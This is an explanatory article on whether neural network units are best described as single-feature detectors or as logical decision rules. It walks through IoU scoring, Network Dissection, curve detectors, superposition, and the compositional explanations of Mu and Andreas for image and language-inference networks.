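# Neurons as Decision Rules or Feature Detectors: The Conceptual Case and the Evidence

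## Background: what a unit is and how its behavior is measured

An artificial neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as a photograph or a passage of text, into an output, such as a label or the next word, by a long series of simple arithmetic steps. A training procedure, rather than a programmer, sets the millions or billions of numbers used in those steps, called weights, by adjusting them until the outputs are good. As a result, even the people who built a network usually cannot say what a given part of it does. Researchers in the field of interpretability try to work out what these parts do.

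One older way to study a neural network is to take a very small part of it, called a unit, and describe in words what it detects, such as curves or dog heads. Other researchers think that many units apply a rule over several things at once. In *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, Mu and Andreas (2020) described one unit in an image network as "water or river, but not blue." The disagreement is about what a unit computes and how researchers measure what it responds to.

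### What a unit computes

A unit receives a list of numbers, multiplies each by a weight, and adds up the results, usually together with a constant. It then passes the sum through a fixed nonlinear function. A common choice is ReLU (rectified linear unit), which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive numbers unchanged. The function's output is the unit's activation. Researchers say that a unit fires when its activation is high or, in some studies, merely above zero.

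*Neuron Interpretation* (Feucht and Bau, 2024) works through a small example in which a unit receives the inputs 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 and has the weights 0.34, −0.02 and 1.01. The weighted sum is 0.068 − 0.008 + 0.606 = 0.666, which ReLU leaves unchanged. At this scale, the weights fully determine the unit's behavior, and they make it respond mostly to the third input and very little to the second. A second unit with the weights −3.33, −4.50 and −0.92 gets a weighted sum of −3.018 from the same inputs, so ReLU sets its activation to zero.

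In a convolutional network, a common design for images, a small set of weights slides across the picture and produces a map of activations, one for each location. This map is called a channel. Most researchers in this literature treat a channel as one unit, though Feucht and Bau note that some reserve "neuron" for a single position within it. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) defines "unit" more broadly, as any single number that a network computes from its input, including weighted mixtures of neurons. The debate over detectors and rules is mainly about single neurons and channels.

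Units are arranged in layers. The first layer receives the raw input, and in the simplest designs each later layer receives the activations of the layer before it. A first-layer unit in an image network can therefore do little more than weigh the colors and brightness of neighboring pixels, which is enough to pick out an edge. A unit in the next layer can weigh edges and so pick out a curve. The nonlinearity is essential because a weighted sum of weighted sums is just another weighted sum, so without ReLU or a similar function the extra layers would add nothing.

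In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) traced this build-up through the weights of InceptionV1, an image classifier. They found a circle detector built from curves, a dog-head detector built from eyes, snout, fur and tongue, and a car detector built from wheels and windows. In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) found the same order when they matched units to labels automatically. Colors and textures dominated the first two convolutional layers of their networks, while more objects and parts of objects appeared in the fifth.

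Language models show a similar but less tidy pattern. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) found many early units that fire for an assortment of short word sequences, and middle-layer units that seem to track a broad property of the text, such as whether it is Python code. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) describes a progression in English from punctuation and function words, through phrases and clauses, to style and discourse structure. Its evidence comes not from single units but from sparse autoencoders, which are auxiliary networks that re-express a layer's activations as a mixture of a few patterns from a large set.

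### Recording where a unit fires

A late unit's weights alone rarely show what it responds to, because its inputs are unlabeled activations. Researchers therefore run the network on a probing dataset, which is a set of inputs labeled with concepts and used to study the unit rather than to train the network. A concept here is a property of the input that people can name and label, such as "water" or "plural noun". Bau and colleagues built a probing dataset called Broden, with labels for scenes, objects, parts, materials, textures and colors, most of them pixel by pixel. A pixel can have several labels, so a black pixel on a cat's leg is labeled "cat", "leg" and "black".

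The researcher records the unit's activation at every location of every image and then picks a threshold. Bau and colleagues set a separate threshold for each unit, so that its activation exceeds the threshold at only 0.5% of locations. A late layer's activation map is much coarser than the image, so they enlarge it to the size of the labels before applying the threshold. The result is a mask that records where the unit fires, with a 1 at every location above the threshold and a 0 everywhere else.

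Thresholds vary between studies. Mu and Andreas kept the 0.5% rule for images, but for a network that compares pairs of sentences, they counted any activation above zero as active. *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (2025) defines the mask by a lower and an upper bound, so that weaker activations can have their own mask.

A label for a concept is also a mask, with a 1 wherever the concept is present, and the usual way to compare the two is intersection over union (IoU). It is the number of locations where unit and concept are both active, divided by the number where at least one of them is:

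IoU = |unit AND concept| / |unit OR concept|

Take an image with ten locations, a unit that fires at four of them, and water at five.

| Location | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit fires | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Water | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Both rows have a 1 at locations 2, 3 and 4, so the intersection is 3. Each of locations 1 to 6 has a 1 in at least one row, so the union is 6. The IoU is 3/6, or 0.5. A score of 1 would mean that the unit fires exactly where there is water, and a score of 0 would mean that it never fires where there is water.

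IoU penalizes descriptions that are too broad or too narrow. Oikarinen and colleagues illustrate this with a unit that fires on pictures of a dog, a cat and another dog, but not on pictures of a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. "Pet" scores 1, "dog" scores 0.67 and "animal" scores 0.5. A researcher who looked only at the pictures that make the unit fire would find "animal" as good as "pet", because both describe all three.

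Scores on real networks are far lower than in these examples. Bau and colleagues called a unit a detector for a concept once its IoU passed 0.04. Scores are low partly because the mask can be much smaller than the area the concept covers. If the mask covers 0.5% of all locations and the concept covers 5%, the IoU cannot exceed 0.1, even if the unit fires only inside the concept. A low IoU is therefore weak evidence that a label is wrong, though it does show that the label and the mask cover different sets of locations.

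The results also depend on the probing dataset. A unit that responds to something the dataset doesn't label will look uninterpretable, as Bau and colleagues acknowledge. The examples without the concept also matter as much as those with it. Gurnee and colleagues give the example of searching for a unit that represents "is a politician". If the dataset contains only names of people, some of them politicians, a unit that responds to anything political will pass the test. If it contains politicians' names and random words, a unit that responds to people in general will pass.

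### Features, polysemantic units and superposition

A feature is a property of the input that the network itself represents. Unlike a concept, it may be something people have no word for. For example, Olah and colleagues found units that fire when one side of a small patch is finely detailed and the other side is smooth, which is a useful clue to the edge of an object against a blurred background. They had not expected such units and had to coin a name for them, "high-low frequency detectors". A feature detector is a unit whose activation indicates the presence of one feature.

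Researchers have no agreed definition of "feature" beyond this rough one. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, prefer to define a feature as a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a unit of its own, though they admit that this is slightly circular. They also consider two other definitions. The first counts any function of the input as a feature, which would make "cat plus car" as good a feature as "cat", and that seems wrong to them. (It would also make every unit a detector of one feature by definition, namely whatever makes it fire.) The second counts only properties that people can understand, but a network could find a chemical structure that nobody has yet described. "Concept" has no settled definition either. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, apply it to any reusable piece of information,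 even one without a natural human description.

A polysemantic unit is one that responds to several things that seem unrelated. The standard example, from Olah and colleagues, is a unit in InceptionV1 that fires for cat faces, fronts of cars and cat legs. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) traces the observation in machine learning back to 2016 and notes that neuroscientists call a similar phenomenon mixed selectivity. The definition says "seem" because whether two things are unrelated is a person's judgment. Gurnee and colleagues concede that it can be hard to tell one feature from a composition of related ones.

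According to the superposition hypothesis, such units exist because a network stores more features than it has units, by spreading each feature over several of them. The activations of a layer with *n* units are *n* numbers, which define a point in *n*-dimensional space. A feature can correspond to a direction in that space, meaning a fixed pattern across the units. Only *n* directions can be perpendicular to one another, but the number of *almost* perpendicular directions grows exponentially with *n*, as Elhage and colleagues point out. A network can therefore store many more than *n* features if slight interference between them is acceptable.

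*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives about the smallest possible case of superposition, two features stored in one number. The first feature adds 1 to the number and the second subtracts 1. A later step reads a positive value as the first feature and a negative value as the second. It makes an error only when both features are present, because they cancel to zero and it reads both as absent. If each feature occurs independently in 1% of inputs, that happens once in 10,000 inputs. Errors are more frequent when the features are more common, so the scheme works well only for rare features.

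Superposition is a proposed cause of polysemanticity, which is a property researchers observe in individual units. The two are easy to confuse, and *Toy Models of Superposition* probably did much to link them in researchers' minds, although it presents superposition as only one explanation. If a layer holds more features than units, at least some units must take part in more than one feature, but units can also do so when the layer has no more features than units.

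A unit that fires for both cats and cars is not, by itself, evidence of superposition. Shi and colleagues show why with two features and two units. The first feature raises both units equally, and the second raises one and lowers the other by the same amount. Each unit responds to both features, so it looks polysemantic. But there are no more features than units, the two feature directions are perpendicular, and a rotation recovers each feature without error. The post *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* lists other ways a unit can look polysemantic without superposition, including when a network encodes features nonlinearly.

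Even if features can lie along any direction, there is a reason to look at single units. Elhage and colleagues argue that ReLU acts on each unit separately, which makes the directions of the individual units special and makes features more likely, though not certain, to line up with them. They call this set of directions a privileged basis.

### What makes a unit fire and what its firing changes

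All the measurements so far concern a unit's input side, meaning which inputs make it fire. Oikarinen and colleagues likewise say that most explanations aim to approximate, in words people can understand, the function from input to activation. A unit also has an output side, which is what its firing changes in later layers and in the network's final answer.

Both sides are easy to see in a transformer, the design behind current language models. At each position in a text, a transformer keeps a running list of numbers, the residual stream, which its layers read and add to. Many of its units sit in blocks called MLPs (multi-layer perceptrons). In the standard version, each unit has one set of weights for reading from the stream and a separate set for writing to it. Many newer models use gated units, which, as *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*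 (2025) explains, read along two directions and write along a third. In both kinds of unit, what the unit writes need not resemble what it reads.

*Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) describes a language model feature that is active mainly on sentences about competition in business and finance, but makes the model more likely to produce words related to war. English connects the two subjects in phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war", but a description based on only the feature's inputs or only its effects would mislead. The researchers also tested descriptions of single units and sparse-autoencoder features across four models. Descriptions based on activating inputs were generally better than output-based ones at predicting what activates a feature, but worse at predicting what happens when a researcher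 amplifies it. Combining both kinds of information generally worked best.

Researchers study the output side by intervening on units. The simplest intervention is ablation, which means switching a unit off, usually by setting its activation to zero, and seeing what changes. Feucht and Bau report that in an image network trained to recognize scenes, removing a single unit that matched "snow" lowered accuracy on "ski resort" by 9 to 10 percent. An IoU score could not have revealed this effect, because it only measures where a unit fires, and a unit can fire in all the right places even if the rest of the network doesn't use it.

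### One feature or a rule

In the grid of ten locations, "water" scored 0.5. Suppose the water at locations 5 and 6 is blue and the rest is not. Then "water AND NOT blue" covers locations 2, 3 and 4. All three are in the unit's mask, and the union contains four locations, so the score rises to 0.75. Mu and Andreas argued from gains like this that some units may be better described as complex decision rules over several concepts than as simple detectors.

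The better score does not establish that the longer description is correct. A longer description has more ways to fit, and the unit might simply detect muddy water, which the dataset has no label for.

The question matters more now that researchers have returned to single units in language models, after several years in which much of the field preferred sparse autoencoders. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that about a hundred MLP units were enough to control how a model matches verbs to their subjects. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) is partly motivated by a 2026 proposal by Cammarata that much apparent polysemanticity comes from units whose triggers are related. If single units are worth studying again, it matters whether naming one feature is enough to describe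 a unit accurately or whether the description needs a rule.

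## The feature-detector view

On the feature-detector view, the right way to describe a unit is to name one feature, such as "curve", and treat the unit's activation as a sign of it. "This unit detects curves" can mean that the unit fires whenever there is a curve, that it fires only when there is a curve, or that later layers use its firing as a sign of a curve. Similarly, a smoke alarm that sounds at every fire may also sound at burnt toast, and even a perfect alarm does nothing for a building with no one there to hear it. *Curve Detectors* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2020) attributes some of the disagreement about detectors to people using the same word for different claims.

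### Origins in neuroscience

The idea is older than modern neural networks. In *What the Frog's Eye Tells the Frog's Brain*, Lettvin, Maturana and colleagues (1959) recorded from single fibers in a frog's optic nerve while they moved objects in front of its eye. Earlier experimenters had mostly used small spots of light. Lettvin and colleagues suspected that spots could mislead, so they also tried geometrical shapes and things a frog would eat or flee from. For each fiber, they looked for the stimulus that excited it most, then for the aspect of it that kept the fiber firing while everything else varied. Almost all the fibers fell into four types, which responded to sharp edges, small convex objects, moving edges and dimming light.

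The convexity fibers became the famous ones. Each fired when a small dark object moved into its part of the visual field and kept firing if the object stopped there. It did not respond to the straight edge of a larger dark square, but it did respond to a corner. In one demonstration, the researchers waved a color photograph of grass and flowers in front of the eye, and the fiber did not fire. It fired strongly when they moved a fly-sized object across the photograph, but not when they fixed the object to the photograph and moved both together. The researchers were tempted to call these fibers "bug perceivers", and philosophers still argue about whether such a cell represents a bug.

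These experiments are good evidence about when the fiber fires, because the researchers tested so many things that were not bugs. They are weaker evidence about how the frog uses the fiber's signals. Lettvin and colleagues traced the fibers to the part of the brain where they end, but did not show that a frog snaps at a fly because these fibers fire. The short name also leaves out much of what they found. They wrote that convexity fibers "require a number of conditions to specify when they will respond", but their convention was to name a fiber after the quality that excites it most. Feucht and Bau count finding the input that makes a neuron fire most strongly among the most common ways to study artificial neurons today.

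Hubel and Wiesel (1962), in *Receptive Fields, Binocular Interaction and Functional Architecture in the Cat's Visual Cortex*, studied 303 cells and classed 233 as "simple". In a simple cell's part of the visual field, regions where light raises its firing lie next to regions where light lowers it, with straight boundaries between them. For many of these cells, the best stationary stimulus was therefore a narrow slit of light at a particular angle. Turning the slit by more than 5 to 10 degrees usually weakened the response greatly or abolished it. Other simple cells responded best to an edge between light and dark. The remaining 70 cells were "complex". One of these did not respond to round spots of any size but responded to a horizontal slit almost anywhere in its field.

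However, a small spot of light inside an excitatory region also raises a simple cell's firing, though by less than a slit or edge does. The term "slit detector" describes only what excites the cell most. It leaves out the map of excitatory and inhibitory regions, from which Hubel and Wiesel could usually predict, at least roughly, how the cell would respond to any other shape.

Horace Barlow, who had worked on the frog's retina himself, did not believe much of the frog results at first, as he recalled in *Pattern Recognition and the Responses of Sensory Neurons* (Barlow, 1969). By then he described the cells as performing "feature extraction", and three years later he built a general theory on such findings. In *Single Units and Sensation* (Barlow, 1972), he proposed five "dogmas", which he admitted were speculative. One is that perception corresponds to the activity of a small selection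 of high-level neurons, each of which stands for a pattern of events about as complex as what a word symbolizes. Another is that rapid firing in such a neuron means high certainty that its "trigger feature" is present. Together these two come close to a full statement of the feature-detector view, including the claim about use, since on Barlow's account perception consists of the activity of these neurons.

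The vision scientist David Marr agreed that nothing else in the brain monitors what the cells do. But he objected, in a passage quoted in Information Philosopher's *Horace Barlow*, that a description of every cell would still leave out the computational theory, an account of what problem the cells solve. The same objection applies to a list of labels for the units of an artificial network.

### Network Dissection

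By 2017 researchers had reported units in image networks that seemed to detect table lamps, bicycle wheels and people. Many relied on visualizations, which a person still had to interpret. Bau and colleagues wanted a score that a computer could calculate for any unit, and their method, Network Dissection, does this in three steps:

1. Run the network on the Broden images and mark the places where the unit's activation exceeds its 0.5% threshold.
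2. Compare the marked places with each of 1,197 labeled concepts. The IoU pools all the images that have some label of the same category, so an object concept competes only on images with labeled objects.
3. Give the unit the one concept with the highest IoU, and count the unit as a detector if that IoU passes the 0.04 cutoff.

IoU drops both when a unit misses part of a concept and when it fires elsewhere, so the score alone doesn't distinguish the two errors. It also contains no information about later layers.

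To check the labels, Bau and colleagues showed people 15 images for each unit, with the most active patches highlighted, and asked whether a phrase described most of the patches. In the fifth convolutional layer of AlexNet, an early image classifier, people accepted the earlier human-written descriptions of 194 of the 256 units. For those units, people accepted 71% of the automatic labels, while a second group accepted 91% of the human-written ones. In the first layer the figures were 37% and 82%, because Broden had few suitable words for what those units respond to. People saw only the patches with the highest activations, so their approval is evidence that the concept is usually present when the unit fires strongly, but not that the unit fires whenever the concept appears.

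Earlier work had found no difference in interpretability between individual units and random mixtures of them. Bau and colleagues tested whether single units are worth labeling by applying a random rotation to the same layer of 256 units. The rotation replaces each unit with a weighted mixture of all of them and loses no information, but the number of different concepts with a detector fell by 80%. This is strong evidence that, in this network, human concepts line up with single units far more often than chance, though it doesn't show that any particular unit responds to only one concept.

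### Features as the basic parts of a network

Olah and colleagues made a bolder claim in *Zoom In*: "Features are the fundamental unit of neural networks." They called it deliberately speculative. In their account, a feature is a direction in a layer's activations, often the direction of a single unit. Weights connect features into circuits, which are small parts of the network that people can read as algorithms.

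Olah and colleagues' main example was a family of units in an early layer of InceptionV1 that respond to curves, each at a different angle. They chose curves as a middle case, because most researchers accept that networks have edge detectors and many doubt that networks have detectors for ears or faces. They gave seven arguments that these units detect curves. Cammarata and colleagues then spent months studying ten of the units, most closely one called 3b:379.

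Drawings provide the best evidence that these units fire when there is a curve. Cammarata and colleagues drew curves at many angles and radii, and some of these drawings raised a unit's activation to 24 standard deviations above its average on natural images. Color and brightness made little difference. When the researchers rotated natural images that excite one unit, its response faded as the response of the next unit in the family grew. However, barely visible changes in angle or curvature could shift a unit's response by several standard deviations.

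They also used feature visualization, which means adjusting an image's pixels step by step to make a unit fire more. The result was always a curve, even when they rewarded variety. This helps rule out the idea that 3b:379 detects clocks. A researcher who looked only at photographs might conclude that it does, because many of the ones that most excite it show clocks.

The case is weaker on natural images. Cammarata labeled more than 800 images by hand without seeing the activations, sorting them into curves, imperfect curves, curves at the wrong angle and images without a curve. When the unit fired strongly, the image reliably had a curve. But strong firing is so rare that the unit would fire weakly or not at all for most of the images he had classed as curves. He and his colleagues attributed this partly to labeling errors and the rarity of clear curves, so they gave no figure for the share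 of curves the unit detects.

The claim that the unit fires only for curves also needs qualification. Curves and imperfect curves made up 55% of its activity, weighted by how strongly it fired. Cammarata and colleagues attributed the rest to noise and to faint curves that a person had missed, citing visualizations of which earlier units had made 3b:379 fire. Their explanation is plausible, but it uses the network's own earlier units to correct the labels meant to test the network. The unit also responds weakly to straight edges and angles. Its response grew as the researchers rounded an angle into a curve, which suggests that it responds to these shapes because they resemble curves, not because it has a second function.

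The weights support this reading. A curve detector has positive weights from simpler curve detectors at each point along its arc, and negative weights from those at opposing angles. Olah and colleagues saw no sign of a second trigger, although they did not understand the many smaller weights. In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) set the weights of an artificial network by hand. Its curve units responded to drawn curves in roughly the same way as the learned ones, across a range of angles and radii. A rare second trigger remains possible, as Olah and colleagues acknowledged.

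Evidence that later layers use the curve detectors comes from the downstream units that take input from them. These units respond to circles, spirals and curved surfaces, and their weights on the curve detectors are what one would expect. Interventions are a more direct test. Feucht and Bau describe a network that generates pictures of churches, in which switching off twenty units that matched trees removed more than half of the tree pixels. Switching on "door" units added doors, but only in sensible places and not, for example, in the sky. Later layers therefore use these units as a sign of a door, but combine them with other information about the scene.

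### What the view gets right

A short label is easy to test. For example, "curve at this angle" predicts how a unit will respond to a drawing unlike anything in the training data, and that prediction can be wrong. Short labels also fit many units in early layers, where the features are simple enough for researchers to draw examples and trace the weights back to the pixels.

Short labels also make circuits easier to read. InceptionV1 has separate pathways for dog heads that face left and dog heads that face right, and each pathway inhibits the other. A later unit responds to both. Olah and colleagues call this unit a dog-head detector, although it could also be described as "left-facing head OR right-facing head". They treat the OR as part of the circuit that builds the detector. Short labels work only if most units have one meaning. If two connected units have five meanings each, the single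 weight between them stands for 25 possible connections. If the labels are right, a researcher should be able to predict the effect of editing a weight, and Olah and colleagues offered this test as a way to prove a claim about a circuit wrong.

Some circuits may be small enough for this to be practical. *Zoom In* mostly covers short stretches of a network, but *Dissecting sparse circuits to high-level visual categories in deep neural networks* extends the idea to output units for whole categories. These circuits needed a median of 5% of the network's connections to reach 85% of the full network's score on a measure of how well a circuit preserves the output unit's function.

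There is also a theoretical reason to expect units with one meaning. Whittington and Dorrell (2026), in *How much neuroscience does a neuroscientist need to know?*, consider two neurons that have to represent two independent quantities. If firing rates cannot be negative and firing uses energy, the neurons can use the least energy when each represents one quantity. ReLU activations cannot be negative either, and penalties on large activations or weights during training can have a similar effect to the energy constraint. The result depends on how the quantities are distributed, so it explains why single-meaning units are common in some networks but does not imply that every unit has a single meaning.

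### Low scores and single labels

The weak point is the step from "best label" to "what the unit detects". Call the share of the unit's marked area that lies on the concept its precision, and the share of the concept that the unit covers its recall. The union of two areas is their sum minus the overlap. Dividing by the overlap gives:

1/IoU = 1/precision + 1/recall − 1

At an IoU of 0.04, the left side is 25. A unit with this score could have 100% precision and 4% recall, firing only on lamps but missing 96% of the lamp area. It could also have 100% recall and 4% precision, covering every lamp but doing 96% of its firing elsewhere. If precision and recall are equal, each is about 8%. A unit resembling any of these cases is labeled a "lamp detector" if its score is even slightly above the cutoff.

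Bau and colleagues found that moving the cutoff changed the number of detectors but not the ranking of networks. A stable ranking is enough for comparing networks, which was their main purpose, but it doesn't show whether a particular unit detects lamps. Switching to another measure doesn't settle that question either. *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs* (2020) points out that different measures of selectivity give divergent estimates, which have led researchers to different conclusions.

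Even the curve detectors, the best-studied case, don't cover all of the network's curve features. The family in 3b has gaps at some angles. Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, used sparse autoencoders to look for features spread across units and found additional curve detectors that fill earlier gaps. This supports the claim that networks are made of features, but it weakens the case for looking for each feature in a single unit.

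Sometimes a poor label can simply be replaced with a better one. Cammarata and colleagues describe a unit in the next layer that looked like a detector of upward-facing curves, except that it also responded at two other angles. Photographs then showed that it responded to the tops of cups and pans seen at a slant. Other units may have no good single label in the dataset. Bau and colleagues mention one that fires on horses and dogs, and another that fires on white ellipsoids and jets. A unit that divides its firing equally between horses and dogs cannot have a precision above 50% for either label. Network Dissection allows only one concept per unit, so it cannot report "horse or dog".

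## Describing a unit by a logical formula

Mu and Andreas kept most of Network Dissection but dropped its limit of one concept per unit, so a description can join several concepts with AND, OR and NOT. They suspected units might be "operationalizing complex decision rules composed of multiple concepts", which a single label cannot express.

### Formulas and their scores

Two rules define the set of possible descriptions:

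1. Every concept in the probing dataset is a formula.
2. If L₁ and L₂ are formulas, then L₁ AND L₂, L₁ OR L₂, and NOT L₁ are formulas too.

The second rule also applies to formulas it has already produced, so formulas can grow without limit. For example, "water", "river" and "blue" are formulas by the first rule, so "water OR river" and "NOT blue" are formulas by the second. Joining these two with AND gives "(water OR river) AND NOT blue". A formula's length is the number of concepts in it, so this one has length three.

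A formula has a mask, just as a concept does. A location gets a 1 for "(water OR river) AND NOT blue" if it has a 1 for water or for river and a 0 for blue. IoU therefore works the same way for formulas, and the method searches for the formula with the highest IoU for a given unit. If formulas can have only one concept, the method is the same as Network Dissection.

Trying every formula would take far too long. With 1,105 concepts and three ways to attach a new one (OR, AND, AND NOT), there are about 12 billion ways to build a formula of up to three different concepts, and each result has to be compared with the unit across the whole dataset. Mu and Andreas instead used beam search, which scores the single concepts and keeps the ten best. It then attaches every concept to each of those ten in each possible way, scores the roughly 33,000 results, and again keeps the ten best. This continues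 up to a maximum length. The search can miss the best formula, as *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* later confirmed, because it can only reach a formula if it kept the earlier stages.

### Unit 483, step by step

Unit 483 belongs to an image network that recognizes scenes. Mu and Andreas used it as their worked example, with these scores:

| Length | Formula | IoU |
|---|---|---|
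| 1 | water | 0.14 |
| 1 | river | 0.08 |
| 1 | blue | 0.006 |
| 2 | water OR river | 0.15 |
| 3 | (water OR river) AND NOT blue | 0.16 |

At the first step, "water" scores highest and "river" scores much lower. "Blue" is almost useless by itself. So is "NOT blue", which scores 0.004 because it covers nearly every location and the unit fires at only 0.5% of them. At the second step, the search joins "river" to "water", which raises the score by 0.01. At the third, it removes the blue water and gains another 0.01. It can still use "blue" at this step because every concept remains available, even if it scored badly alone.

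A little algebra shows what these gains mean. Let I be the intersection of unit and formula, and U their union. Suppose that adding "OR river" brings in h new locations where the unit fires and m new locations where it does not. The h locations were already in the union, because the unit fires there, so the new score is (I + h)/(U + m). This is higher than I/U exactly when

h/m > I/U.

Adding "AND NOT blue" makes the formula exclude h locations where the unit fires and m where it does not. The score changes from I/U to (I − h)/(U − m), which is higher exactly when h/m < I/U.

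At an IoU of 0.15, then, excluding blue water helps as long as the unit fires at fewer than 15 blue-water locations for every 100 where it doesn't fire, or up to 13% of all blue-water locations. It fires at 0.5% of all locations on average, so it could fire on blue water at 26 times its usual rate and still get the formula "AND NOT blue". The formula shows only that blue water is a worse match than the rest of the water, but a person who reads "water or river, but not blue" would probably think that blue stops the unit from firing.

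Mu and Andreas score this formula at 0.16 in the worked example and 0.13 in a later figure. They don't explain the difference, which is larger than the whole improvement from "water" to the final formula.

### Formulas for an image network

Mu and Andreas studied all 512 units in the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-18, a fairly small convolutional network trained on the Places365 scene photographs. They probed the units with ADE20K, a dataset of densely labeled scenes. Its 1,105 concepts cover scenes, objects, parts and colors.

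The mean IoU was 0.059 with single labels and 0.099 with formulas of up to ten concepts, a rise of 68%. Longer formulas added little. If precision and recall are equal, both rose from about 11% to about 18%. The formulas fit better than single labels, but the unit still does not fire in most of the area that a typical formula covers.

Some rise in IoU was certain in advance. Makinwa, La Rosa and Capobianco (2021), in *Detection Accuracy for Evaluating Compositional Explanations of Units*, objected that IoU favors longer formulas by design, since the search can always keep the shorter formula if no longer one scores higher. By the algebra above, adding a concept with OR raises an IoU of 0.059 if the unit fires at just 5.6% of the new locations. That rate is eleven times the unit's average, so the concept is related to the unit, but the relation can be weak.

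Unit 106 is the best case for formulas. Network Dissection labels it "bullring", an oddly specific concept for a scene classifier's unit, with an IoU of 0.05. The score rises to 0.12 with three concepts and 0.17 with ten. The longest formula lists bullrings, pitches, volleyball courts, batter's boxes, baseball stadiums, baseball fields, tennis courts and badminton courts, and excludes football fields and railings. Mu and Andreas concluded that the unit detects sports fields in general, except football fields. Nearly all the added concepts belong to one recognizable family, which a search that was fitting noise would be unlikely to produce. The football exception is less secure than the family, for the same reason as with blue water. Nothing in the formula explains why a unit for sports fields should treat football differently.

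To see how typical this is, Mu and Andreas inspected 128 randomly chosen units by hand, along with their ten-concept formulas. They judged that 88 of them (69%) had learned a meaningful combination. The other 40 (31%) were polysemantic, such as unit 314, with "operating room OR castle OR bathroom".

They sorted the 88 meaningful units into three kinds:

- **50 units** fired for things that are alike in both name and appearance. Unit 192 has "skyscraper OR lighthouse OR water tower", and unit 310 has "sink OR bathtub OR toilet".
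- **28 units** fired for things that look alike although their names are unrelated, such as a unit for cradles, buses and fire escapes, which share vertical rails.
- **10 units** had formulas of the form "L₁ AND NOT L₂", which Mu and Andreas call specialization. Unit 483 is one. Another is unit 432, with "attic AND NOT floor AND NOT bed".

Specialization, the kind that looks most like a rule with a condition attached, accounts for 8% of the sample. Most of the meaningful formulas are lists joined by OR. Sorting the formulas also required human judgment, because the search returns a list and a person decides whether its items belong together.

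Mu and Andreas also printed the formulas for the first 40 units without selecting among them, which gives a fairer picture than the showcase examples. Many improve as unit 106 does. Unit 7, for example, goes from "vineyard" at 0.057 to "vineyard OR orchard OR corn field" at 0.127, which is clearly a better description of a unit that fires on planted fields. For unit 32, however, the best single label is "red", at 0.045. With three concepts the search drops "red" and returns "fire station OR bullring OR boxing ring", at 0.058, and the longer formula adds throne rooms, telephone booths and buses. Mu and Andreas summarized the unit as "red things", and "red" is the better explanation despite its lower score, because the higher-scoring formula is a list of places where red things tend to be.

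Formulas distinguish units that share a single-concept label. Network Dissection labels 15 units "pool table" and 12 "house", and only 42% of its labels belong to a single unit. At length 3, 97% of the formulas are unique, and at length 10 all of them are. Mu and Andreas took this as evidence of "significant specialization in neuron function". But the uniqueness is partly due to the number of possible formulas. There are billions, so two units with almost the same function will rarely get exactly the same one. "Sink OR toilet OR bathtub" (three units) and "sink OR toilet OR countertop" (two units) are different formulas, but it's doubtful that they describe different functions.

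Makinwa and colleagues tried to compare short and long descriptions with a measure that does not favor length. Their measure, detection accuracy, is the share of images containing the described thing in which the unit fires on at least part of it. They re-ran both methods on the same layer. By IoU, the three-concept formula beat the single label for 99.8% of the units. By detection accuracy, the formula won for only 43%, and the single label won for 56%. This result varies by network, and in AlexNet formulas won for 61% of the units. Detection accuracy is also biased, because it ignores where else the unit fires. A unit that fires on every dog would score as well on "poodle" as on "dog". The re-test therefore shows that the near-universal advantage of formulas comes from the choice of IoU as the measure, but not that half of the formulas are wrong.

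### Word rules in a language network

The second study used natural language inference. The network receives two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and must classify whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither (neutral). The network was trained on 570,000 sentence pairs from the Stanford Natural Language Inference (SNLI) corpus. It combines the two sentences into one list of numbers and passes it through two layers of 1,024 units. Mu and Andreas studied the second layer, using 10,000 further pairs as the probing dataset.

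Here each unit has one activation for the whole sentence pair rather than a map of locations, so IoU counts pairs. Most concepts indicate whether one of the 2,000 most common words, or a part of speech such as a plural noun, appears in the premise or in the hypothesis. Four more indicate how many words the two sentences share. Mu and Andreas added an operator called NEIGHBORS, which replaces a word with an OR over the five words closest to it in meaning, as measured by a standard set of word vectors.

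Many of the formulas they found are crude rules about words. The table simplifies five of them.

| Unit | Fires roughly when | IoU | Effect on the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 870 | the premise contains "man" and the hypothesis does not | 0.123 | toward contradiction |
| 15 | the hypothesis contains "eating", "sitting" or "sleeping" | 0.239 | toward contradiction |
| 99 | the sentences share more than 75% of their words | 0.118 | toward entailment |
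| 39 | the hypothesis contains "nobody" | 0.465 | toward contradiction |
| 473 | the premise contains a noun, and the hypothesis lacks "sleeping", "alone" and "nobody" | 0.586 | away from contradiction |

None of these rules is a sound way to decide whether one sentence follows from another, since a hypothesis with "sleeping" in it may well be true, but they work on SNLI because of how its creators collected it. Crowd workers saw a photo caption and had to write one sentence that was definitely true, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (2018), Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues showed that the workers fell into habits, such as contradicting a caption by adding a negation or by writing that the people in it were asleep, which contradicts almost any activity. A simple classifier given only the hypothesis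 got 67% of the answers right, against 34% for always giving the most common answer. New models can still learn these habits from the data, and *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) reports 57.7% for a model given only hypotheses.

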